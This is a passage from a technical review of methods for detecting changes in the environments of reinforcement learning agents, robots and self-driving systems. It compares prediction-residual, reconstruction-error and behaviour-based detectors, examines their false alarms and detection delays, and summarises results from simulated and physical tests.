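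*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) introduces SWOKS, a detector designed specifically for such changes. At each step, SWOKS combines the network's internal code, the action and the reward into one point, multiplying the reward by the square root of the code's length so that the code does not outweigh it. It detects changes from these points rather than from reconstruction error, by measuring how far recent sets of points lie from older ones and applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the distances.

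To limit false alarms from repeated testing, Dick and colleagues use a significance level of 0.001 and increase the older distances by 10% before each comparison, so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. In a simulated maze with four tasks that differed only in where the reward was, the agent appeared to learn all four. But when they increased the distances by 40%, the detector classified the other three tasks as the first.

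To recognize an old task, the agent has to try its stored policies one after another and compare the results with earlier data. Dick and colleagues argue that no detector can avoid this when the tasks look the same. For example, if the reward could be in any of four corners and nothing visible indicates which, the agent can find it only by going to the corners.

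## Experiments with agents that predict the next observation

A robot faces a poster, with a window to its left and a door to its right. Someone swaps two wires, so the command "left" now turns the robot right and vice versa. If the robot chooses its turns at random and equally often, any sequence of views is as likely as it was before the swap. The autoencoder's errors depend only on what the robot sees, so no test on those errors can detect the fault.

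A world model can detect a change in which view follows a command, because it predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. The prediction residual is the difference between that prediction and what the agent then observes. Suppose a robot's command to turn left used to bring a window into view and now brings a door into view. The window view has four pixels with brightness (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), the door view has (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9), and the autoencoder reconstructs each with a mean squared error of 0.01. When the robot commands a left turn, the model predicts the window, but the door appears. Every pixel is wrong by 0.8, so the mean squared residual is 0.64, while the reconstruction error is still 0.01.

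*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) defines both signals for one agent. It calls the autoencoder's error "novelty" and the dynamics model's error "surprise", and adds them to guide exploration. Other researchers use the residual to raise alarms.

### Three detectors built on predictions

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) builds two detectors on DreamerV2, a widely used world model. At each step, DreamerV2 updates a summary *h* of the past, including the latest action. It then uses *h* alone to predict a distribution over codes *z* for the next image. When the image *x* arrives, the encoder combines it with *h* to produce a corrected distribution. A decoder can turn a code from either distribution into a picture.

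The pixel method, PP-Mare, decodes one picture from before the model receives the image and one from after, and raises an alarm if their mean absolute difference exceeds a threshold λ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\hat x^{\,i}_{\text{before}}-\hat x^{\,i}_{\text{after}}\big| > \lambda .$$

In the wiring example, the decoder draws a window before and a door after, and the two pictures differ by about 0.8. Plain reconstruction error would compare the second picture with the camera image, but the camera image affects PP-Mare only through the code. If the decoder cannot draw a new object, the object will be missing from both pictures, so PP-Mare may stay low when plain reconstruction error would rise.

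The other detector, the KL bound, compares the codes themselves. It treats an observation as normal as long as

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big]}_{\text{surprise}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big]}_{\text{distance from a blind guess}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big]}_{\text{distance from the image-only code}} ,$$

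where *h*₀ is an empty history. The surprise is how far the image moves the code from what the history and action predicted. The next term is how far the final code lies from a guess made with neither history nor image. The last is how far it lies from the code that the model infers from the image without any history. The right-hand side is therefore a measure of how much the image alone improves on a blind guess, and the agent raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds it.

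Suppose the three terms are 0.5, 12 and 4 on a normal left turn. The surprise of 0.5 is well below 12 − 4 = 8, so there is no alarm. After the wires are swapped, the surprise might jump to 11, which exceeds 8 and raises the alarm. If the camera instead returned pure noise, the image-only code might be further from the final code than the blind guess is, say 14 compared with 12. The right-hand side would then be 12 − 14 = −2, and the alarm would be certain because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative.

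The bound needs no tuned threshold, which is useful because designers cannot tune a threshold on changes that have not happened yet. But it also has no significance level, so they cannot adjust the balance between false alarms and detection delay. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as an approximation, not a strict guarantee. Unlike ordinary distances, divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, so the bound can fail even when nothing in the environment is new.

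The comparison method was the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern developed in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). For each feature of the observation, RIQN trains a network with memory that draws samples of the feature's next value. The anomaly score is the mean absolute difference between the samples and the true value, averaged over an ensemble of five models. CUSUM then accumulates the scores. In the original design, the networks receive past observations but no actions.

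### Results in 41 changed environments

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in Minigrid, four Atari games and the DeepMind Control suite, where the agents observed four simulated bodies through images. They then moved each agent, without retraining, into changed versions of its environment. The main text gives 300 episodes per changed environment, and the appendix gives 50,000 steps. The researchers tuned the thresholds of PP-Mare and RIQN for each environment.

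In the unchanged environments, the KL bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% and PP-Mare's was at most 4%. RIQN's averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in the Control suite, and reached 52% in Minigrid. If these are rates per step, as in Danesh and Fern's work, even 1% would mean frequent false alarms.

The table gives the mean delay in steps, then the AUC, for some of the changes. The delays for the KL bound come from the full inequality, but its AUC comes from the surprise term alone.

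| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid: movement actions reversed | ≤ 0.01; 0.991 | 0.1; 0.962 | 2.3; 0.890 |
| Kangaroo: agent suddenly on another floor | 9.9; 0.787 | 85.2; 0.281 | 166.3; 0.541 |
| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8; 0.949 | 24.1; 0.882 | 157.3; 0.390 |
| Humanoid: heavy image noise | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 258.5; 0.372 | 1.5; 0.982 |
| Walker: friction raised | 17.3; 0.961 | 2.4; 0.943 | 10.6; 0.700 |
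| Walker: friction raised further | 5.9; ≥ 0.99 | 2.0; 0.962 | 13.6; 0.722 |
| Quadruped: joints strongly damped | 112.9; 0.507 | 52.9; 0.415 | 103.0; 0.489 |

The reversed actions are the closest test of the wiring example, and both world-model detectors detected the change almost immediately. RIQN also did fairly well, surprisingly for a method that receives no actions. This is probably because a trained policy nearly always takes the same action in the same situation, so RIQN can infer the next action from past observations. If the robot turned at random, RIQN would have no way to detect the reversal.

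PP-Mare had a higher AUC than the surprise term on only two of the 41 changes. None of the methods could tell the damped quadruped from the normal one. RIQN was often the quickest in the Control suite, but Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that this may be due to its many false alarms. The same doubt applies to Danesh and Fern's own results, where RIQN's mean delays were about 3 to 7 steps and its false-alarm rate was around 10%. A detector that fired at random on one step in ten would raise an alarm after about ten steps.

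How well changes are detected also depends on the world model. When the cars froze in the game Freeway, the AUC was 0.985 with DreamerV2 and 0.681 with a transformer-based world model.

### Why the pixel method fails, and where it is faster

Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute PP-Mare's weaker results to the fact that pixel error can be small for an important change and large for a trivial one. This explanation fits the floor swap in Kangaroo, where the agent is a small figure on a large screen. It also fits PP-Mare's success in detecting friction changes, since a walker that loses its rhythm has its whole body in an unexpected position.

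The noise result is harder to explain this way. Heavy noise alters every pixel, yet PP-Mare's AUC was 0.372. A score that was only insensitive to meaning should have an AUC near 0.5, and one this far below means the score usually fell when the noise began. I suspect this happened because both pictures come from the decoder, which never learned to produce noise. If noisy images all lead to much the same vague code, the pictures before and after will resemble each other. Plain reconstruction error, which uses the camera image, would probably have detected this change.

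The surprise term had a higher AUC than PP-Mare in both friction tests, so PP-Mare's fast detection on the walker does not show that it is the better score. PP-Mare's threshold was tuned for the walker, while the KL bound was not tuned. The fast detection may also be an artefact. The friction changes apply from the first step of an episode, and the appendix reports that both world-model scores are naturally high in the first few steps, before the model has any history. One false alarm at the start of every 500-step episode would look like very fast detection here, but the false-alarm rate would be only 0.2%, well within the reported limit.

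### Alarms about places the agent never visited

In another Minigrid test, the goal stopped working, so the episode continued after the agent reached it. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted only transitions involving that goal as truly new. By that standard, the KL bound had an accuracy of 0.49, PP-Mare 0.46 and RIQN 0.21.

In training, the agent had always started on the left of the map and walked through a door to the goal on the right, so it had hardly ever looked back at the door from the far side. Once the goal failed, the agent wandered and saw that view. The world model predicted it badly, and the detector raised an alarm even though the door had not changed. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the map, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

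An alarm can therefore occur when the world hasn't changed, because the agent is looking somewhere for the first time. Behaviour affects reconstruction error in the same way, but the problem may be worse for a world model, which has to learn what every action does in every place. It gets worse as the policy improves, because the agent then visits fewer places. More exploration helps, though in this test the designers knew which part of the map to add.

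### From a residual to an alarm

Mittag and colleagues ran an autoencoder and their own action-conditioned model, PEDM, on the same simulated lander. PEDM is an ensemble that samples several possible next states, and its score is the squared distance from the true next state to the nearest sample. PEDM's AUC averaged 0.874 over nine kinds of fault, compared with 0.705 for the autoencoder. PEDM was also the best of eight detectors for slow mechanical wear (0.869) and for a sudden change in how far the lander moves per step (0.927).

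PEDM's alarms were much worse than its scores. Its mean delay was 272 steps, compared with 130 for the autoencoder, counting each miss as 334 steps. The benchmark set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, and individual scores rarely exceeded it. When the fault affected only steps on which the main engine fired, PEDM raised no alarms in 20 episodes.

The AUC for that last fault was just 0.636, but a low value is hard to avoid there. If the engine fires on a share *q* of steps and the fault leaves the other steps as they were, even a perfect score has an AUC of only

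$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.5 = 0.5+\frac{q}{2},$$

or 0.65 for *q* = 0.3. A detector that adds up evidence could still find such a fault with near certainty. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related criticism of this whole family, which is that the decision rules use the score of each step by itself and ignore the history of scores.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* does use the history, by applying CUSUM to the dynamics loss of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, in an agent that is still learning. After gravity doubled, the alarm came within 200 to 1,000 frames in three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. The loss is logged every 100 frames, so the alarm needed two to ten values. Surprise computed on fresh transitions was too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm reliably. This differs from the KL bound's results, perhaps because this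 agent received body measurements instead of images.

The agent standardizes each loss against the previous 100 or so, to avoid false alarms caused by its own learning. Like other moving references, this hides slow change. With the paper's settings, and ignoring noise, a drift slower than one standard deviation per 110 values (11,000 frames) never accumulates toward an alarm. The paper leaves gradual drift to future work.

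A world model that predicts one step ahead can miss slow change even without a moving baseline. If a sensor drifts, the past readings the model predicts from have drifted almost as far as the new one, so the prediction is nearly right. Danesh and Fern tested this by predicting 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Longer horizons clearly improved the AUC for sensor drift but worsened it for a sensor that suddenly went dead. They also delay detection by at least the length of the horizon. For most models, changes in dynamics were harder to detect than sensor faults, with average AUCs across the seven environments of 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics changes and 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults.

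### What a large residual means

A world model predicts appearance as well as motion, so a change in either can raise its prediction error. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) measured both effects in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. Giving three world models the reverse of the true action raised their error every time, which is necessary for detecting swapped actions, but recolouring the scene also raised it. In DINO-WM, a model that predicts encodings of images, a colour shift raised the error by 0.050 and a wrong action raised it by 0.003, even though the researchers had matched the two changes for how much they altered the pixels.

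They also made videos of a simulated ball that reached either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stopped or fell. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2, a large video model, had a higher mean prediction error for stopping than for falling in both cases. A single error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every clip in which the ball stopped on the platform.

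*No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports a much better result, with errors on impossible transitions 10 to 1,000 times the normal error on nearly every clip. The two findings are compatible because that test compares each clip's error with the same clip's normal error, while a fixed threshold has to work across scenes that differ in difficulty. An agent that has visited a place before can compare new residuals with old ones from there, which is closer to the per-clip comparison.

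An agent with both an autoencoder and a model that predicts the next observation can narrow down the cause of a change. If the prediction error rises and the reconstruction error does not, the images are probably familiar and the dynamics have changed. A change in appearance, such as new wallpaper, would usually raise both errors. The inference fails when the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images well.

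One large residual also does not show that the change will last. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains that a single prediction error generally cannot distinguish a changed environment, where an agent should trust the new observation, from a faulty observation, where it should trust its old beliefs.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, chose the second response. When an agent has several sensors, it uses the subset that gives the least surprise. When it has only one, it rejects any image with a high reconstruction loss and acts on its own prediction instead. This kept rewards higher in driving simulations with corrupted sensors, though at least one sensor always worked in the tests with several. After a lasting change, however, the same rule could make the agent ignore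 the observations it needs.

### Planning within what the model knows

A world model can also go wrong before anything has changed, if a planner asks it about situations that were missing from its training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use reconstruction error to prevent this. Their planner samples many sequences of actions, and DINO-WM predicts the codes of the states that would follow. A VAE trained on the same data then reconstructs each predicted code. The cost of a plan is

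$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(z_i),$$

where *L*_goal is the distance between the final state and the goal, and *w* sets how strongly the planner avoids states that the VAE rebuilds badly.

The researchers deliberately used little training data and tested the planner on simulated grains, rope and cloth. With the penalty, the final distance to the goal fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The figures are averages over only five scenes and use the best weight for each material. With a weight of 0.125, the grains ended up further from the goal than with no penalty, and the results for cloth went up and down as the weight grew.

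Here the error is computed for an imagined state, so it doesn't indicate whether the real environment has changed. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty biases the agent against unseen states. In the fake-goal room, such an agent would avoid looking back at the door, which would prevent the misleading alarm but also keep the model from learning that view.

### Behaviour and reward

To detect a change that leaves the images familiar and each step predictable, an agent has to monitor something other than reconstruction or prediction error. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) monitor behaviour with a method called BADA. It turns each sequence of states, actions and rewards into a short code, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the codes from two successive rounds of training. To decide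 whether the distance is large, it pools the codes, shuffles them, splits them again and recomputes the distance many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original.

In four scenarios of the shooting game ViZDoom, BADA had F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.95, compared with 0.35 to 0.80 for CRL-Unsup, which looks for a gap between short-term and long-term average reward and needs a threshold set by hand. BADA scored lowest when the number of enemies was reduced, a change that affected behaviour less directly than new lighting did.

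BADA works best once the policy has settled, because learning changes behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Its F1 score was 0.89 with two changes in a run and 0.56 with nine, possibly because the policy had not settled before the next change. BADA also compares neighbouring rounds, which makes slow change hard to detect. Most of the changes in these tests were visible, such as new lighting, textures or maps, so the tests do not show how well BADA detects changes that do not affect the images. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024), develops further detectors that use Bayesian uncertainty or learned dynamics.

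Reward is the most direct signal of whether a change matters, but average reward may fall only after the agent has done damage, and it reveals little about the cause. A world model that predicts reward can reveal the change sooner. If fruit that used to add 1 point now subtracts 1, the reward residual is 2 at the first fruit, even though the images match their predictions perfectly. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* therefore monitors both the reward and observation residuals, including on a physical car. However, neither residual changes if the agent has stopped picking up the fruit.

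## Trials on robots and driving systems

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, by Fabian Domberg and Georg Schildbach, describes a physical 1:10 scale model car that drives around a laboratory track. The car monitors both its reward and its observations, detects a change from its prediction residuals, and then retrains itself without human help.

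### A model car that retrains itself

Domberg and Schildbach first train DreamerV3 in the normal way until it stops improving. When the robot is in use, the world model continually predicts the next 15 steps, and the robot later compares these predictions with what happened. For a single state variable *x*, such as the car's speed, the error is

$$e_{t,x} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\big|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\big| .$$

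The observation residual is the average of these errors over all state variables. The reward residual uses the same formula with the reward in place of *x*. The robot keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of each residual and reports a change when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean. Like other rolling baselines, this one can adjust to a slow change, so the robot may miss it.

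A sudden change takes 0.75 seconds to reach its full effect on the residual, because the residual is averaged over 15 steps and the car runs at 20 steps a second.

If the residuals were independent and Gaussian, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm about once every 370 steps, or every 18 seconds. Neighbouring residuals share most of their steps, so false alarms would come in bursts with longer gaps between them. Domberg and Schildbach don't report how many false alarms occurred or how many changes the robots missed.

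After an alarm, DreamerV3 resumes its usual training, using only data from after the change because older data may reflect different dynamics. Training stops when the robot's reward, residuals and several internal training measures have all settled.

Two of the three test robots were simulated. A two-legged walker largely recovered within 10,000 steps after the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint was halved, averaged over ten runs. A four-legged ANYmal robot lost two thirds of the speed in one hind leg and walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, averaged over nine runs. In another run, the ANYmal's training never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

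The car learned to drive in a simulator for 10 million steps, with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting the walls. When the researchers moved the trained model to the real car, the observation residual rose sharply at once, and the reward fell soon afterwards. The car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving stabilized after about 10,000 steps of retraining, or eight minutes. After 40,000 steps, the reward had returned to its simulator level, and retraining ended.

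This change was easy to detect because the whole vehicle and track were new to the world model. For a subtler change, the researchers put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip, which made the car slip and sometimes spin out of control in corners. The reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation residual barely moved and only became more variable. In the logs of individual variables, the error for angular velocity (how fast the car turns) had a clear peak. After about 10,000 more steps, the car learned to drive slightly slower.

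### How averaging hid the socks

Domberg and Schildbach think that averaging over the variables probably hid this peak. For example, if the car has 20 state variables whose errors vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.045. The car then raises an alarm when the average exceeds 1.13, which is three standard deviations above the mean.

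If the socks double the angular-velocity error from 1 to 2, that error rises by five standard deviations, but the average rises only from 1.00 to 1.05, or 1.1 of its own standard deviations. The angular-velocity error would have to reach about 3.7 to trigger the alarm by itself. In general, a rise of *k* standard deviations in one of *d* independent variables raises the average by only *k*/√*d* of its own standard deviations. If all the errors tend to rise and fall together, for example on a bumpy stretch of track, the average is as noisy as a single error, and the same doubling raises it by just a quarter of a standard deviation.

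The robot could instead test each variable separately. With 20 variables, it would need a limit of about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 3 to keep the same overall rate of false alarms, and the angular-velocity error would easily exceed that. But separate tests are worse at detecting a small change that affects every variable. If all 20 errors rise by 0.2, each rises by one standard deviation, while their average rises by 4.5 of its own. If either kind of change is possible, the robot could run both tests.

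Averaging the error over time also weakens the signal. The car slipped mainly in corners, and a three-step slip accounts for only a fifth of the steps in a 15-step average.

Reconstruction error has the same weakness because it averages over pixels. If a new object covers 1% of the image and raises the squared error there from 0.01 to 0.06, the image's mean error rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0105.

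Monitoring the reward shows whether a change affects the task. The reward is also a single number, so its prediction error isn't averaged with errors in other variables. The world model had learned to predict the reward of a car with good grip, so its reward predictions should have been too high once the socks were on. The paper does not report which residual triggered the alarm, but the reward residual seems more likely.

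### Faults in one joint and a blow from a broomstick

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) reported that some changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error but visible in the errors of individual variables. Changes to the whole environment, such as stronger gravity, often caused small errors in many variables, while a fault in one part caused larger errors in the few variables closely connected to it.

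One test used a simulated arm that picks up a ball and holds it at a target. When the researchers tripled the elbow's gear ratio, the largest errors appeared in the elbow's rotational velocity, and the errors for the shoulder and wrist hardly changed. The smoothed average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. However, it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. To avoid this, the robot would have to compare each error with normal errors from the same stage of the task.

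In a physical test, a 600-gram quadcopter flew around the corners of a square until someone hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error rose to a clear peak and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance. The errors were larger and less steady than in a simulation of the same test, partly because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one. A detector may therefore need a higher threshold on a real robot than in simulation.

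The blow was a temporary change, so an agent that retrained after every such peak would waste a lot of time. The reward error fell slightly when the broomstick struck, because the reward in this task depends on the quadcopter's position relative to its next waypoint. Domberg and Schildbach warn against treating prediction error as a direct measure of safety. For a car, they suggest giving more weight to sideways errors than to errors along the road, which the car can correct more easily.

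### Autoencoders that monitor cameras

Earlier systems applied reconstruction error directly to camera images. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a vision-guided robot that uses a neural network to navigate in familiar types of environments. When its autoencoder reconstructs an image poorly, the robot treats the image as novel and reverts to a cautious policy, so a false alarm only slows it down. In familiar environments, the robot navigated 50% faster than with the cautious policy alone.

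SelfOracle is designed to predict when a self-driving car will crash or leave the road. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested it in the Udacity driving simulator with three driving networks on three tracks (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019). They trained autoencoders on images of normal driving, then added darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew stronger and weaker over 60-second periods.

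To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The designer chooses what share of the distribution lies above the threshold, either 5% or 1% in the main results. SelfOracle compares the threshold with a moving average of recent errors, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. A prediction counted as correct only if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

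With the 5% threshold, a VAE predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) and raised a false alarm in 4.6% of the windows from normal driving, or about one a minute. With the 1% threshold, it raised about one false alarm every 25 minutes and predicted 56% of failures. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the results do not support that rate.

With the 5% threshold, the simplest autoencoder, which had a single hidden layer, predicted 72% of failures, while a convolutional one predicted only 4%. A low false alarm rate in normal driving is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a detector will predict.

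Cai and Koutsoukos tested their combination of a VAE and a conformal martingale in CARLA, another driving simulator. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance from camera images so that the car could brake in time. The researchers had trained the network and the VAE with rain settings between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100, and they counted any higher setting as unfamiliar. In each test, the rain increased for three to five seconds. The rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery.

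Of 200 test episodes, 92 went above 20. The VAE detector caught all 92 under each of the six reported combinations of settings, and it raised either no false alarms or two in the other 108 episodes. The average delay was 18 to 20 frames, or just under a second. At its initial speed, the car travels about 25 metres in that time.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames and do not mention using separate episodes for this search. The final alarm comes from a CUSUM on the logarithm of the martingale, so it has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, like the β-VAE method's alarm. Even in familiar rain, a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly raised the score for a while.

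### Unfamiliar input and imminent failure

The rain test measures whether an alarm identifies unfamiliar input, whereas SelfOracle's measures whether it predicts that the system is about to fail. An alarm can be right about one and wrong about the other, because a car may drive safely through its first snowfall or crash on a familiar road in sunshine.

In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 episodes in which black lines painted on the road were meant to steer a self-driving network off course. The detector raised an alarm in every episode, but the car crashed in only 69. The detector therefore caught every unfamiliar road in this test, but about a third of its alarms would have been false if treated as predictions of a crash. The table compares these episodes with Stocco and colleagues' results for the VAE in changed weather and light.

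| Test | Alarm and failure | Alarm without failure | Failure without alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% threshold | 405 | 1,027 | 121 |
| SelfOracle, 1% threshold | 294 | 619 | 232 |
| Painted lines | 69 | 36 | 0 |

With the 5% threshold, 72% of SelfOracle's alarms in changed conditions were not followed by a failure. The stricter threshold reduced this share only to 68% and nearly doubled the number of missed failures. Many of the unfamiliar images came from stretches where the car was driving safely, so the threshold was not the main problem.

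The counts also understate how often false alarms occurred, because Stocco and colleagues left out repeated ones on the grounds that the first alarm would already have started a safety response. Their convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms with the 1% threshold, and its results cover 16,242 windows of safe driving. The VAE's results with the 5% threshold cover only 8,649. If the missing windows are all repeats, the VAE's alarm was on in 53% of the windows in which the car was driving safely in changed conditions, and a monitor that slowed the car at every alarm would have slowed it unnecessarily about half that time.

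SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the artificial weather, such as snow, was already present and growing. SelfOracle may have raised an alarm six seconds before a crash because of the snow rather than anything that led to the crash.

A later test of SelfOracle includes the opposite case, in which the system fails on familiar input. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle with an ensemble of 50 driving networks that raises an alarm when its members disagree about the steering angle. The test used the same simulator and 265 failures. Some failures happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others happened in sunshine because the researchers deliberately used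 faulty driving networks. The table gives the percentage of failures each method predicted.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle, 1 s before | SelfOracle, 2 s before | SelfOracle, 3 s before | Ensemble, 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100 | 96 | 89 | 100 |
| Moderate weather | 98 | 91 | 62 | 70 |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 82 | 49 | 41 | 81 |

SelfOracle did well when strange images caused the failure. With a faulty network, it predicted 82% of failures one second ahead, but fewer than half two or three seconds ahead. I suspect the higher figure comes from the car's own movement. As the car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera records the road from an angle that was rare in training, so the reconstruction error rises even though the environment hasn't changed. By then the car has little time left. Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as enough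 to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour.

The ensemble's advantage with faulty networks makes sense because its score comes from the steering decisions as well as the images. It also raised far fewer false alarms. Averaged over all the tests, 96% of its alarms were correct, compared with 60% for SelfOracle. Even an ensemble of five networks predicted more failures than SelfOracle on average, and took less computing time per image.

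In *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via task-aware generative uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues replace an unfamiliar image with a range of familiar ones it might correspond to, then predict collisions from each. If the strange part of the image is irrelevant to the task, the predictions agree and the robot can carry on. In tests with simulated and real data, this improved the trade-off between how long a robot could stay autonomous and how many impending crashes it avoided.

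A designer with enough recorded failures can also train a monitor to predict failure directly. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) did this for a network that plans a car's path, counting a large error in the planned path as a failure. A monitor that used the network's internal features had an AUC of 0.868. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features gave no clear improvement. The best predictors of failure for this task therefore did not include a measure of how familiar the image was. Unlike an autoencoder, which needs only normal data, such a monitor needs examples of failures, and it may not work for kinds of failure that are missing from its training data.

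### Recent comparisons and slow changes in weather

SelfOracle is still a common baseline. *EvoEye* (2026) compares it with a newer monitor for detecting unsafe driving. The researchers set the thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and required three consecutive warnings. The new monitor detected 33.3% of unsafe scenarios in one setting and 82.6% in another, while SelfOracle detected 29.3% and 67.7%. Detection rates differed much more between settings than between monitors, so a rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

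Some of SelfOracle's success in simulation may come from flaws in the simulated images. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests SelfOracle on Alpamayo, a modern driving model, in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. When the car leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to render views that the original cameras hardly covered, and the images contain visible flaws. These flaws raise the reconstruction error, which helps SelfOracle detect that the car is off course. A real camera would not produce them, so SelfOracle would probably detect fewer such departures on a real road.

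None of these driving tests covers weather or light that changes at a natural pace. The rain in CARLA reached full strength within five seconds, and even the 60-second cycles in Udacity are much faster than a real sunset. SelfOracle's autoencoder and threshold are fixed, so it should raise an alarm at about the same level of darkness whether night falls in a minute or an hour. But that level depends on the images the autoencoder was trained on, and the driving network may fail well before it gets that dark or continue to drive safely long after.
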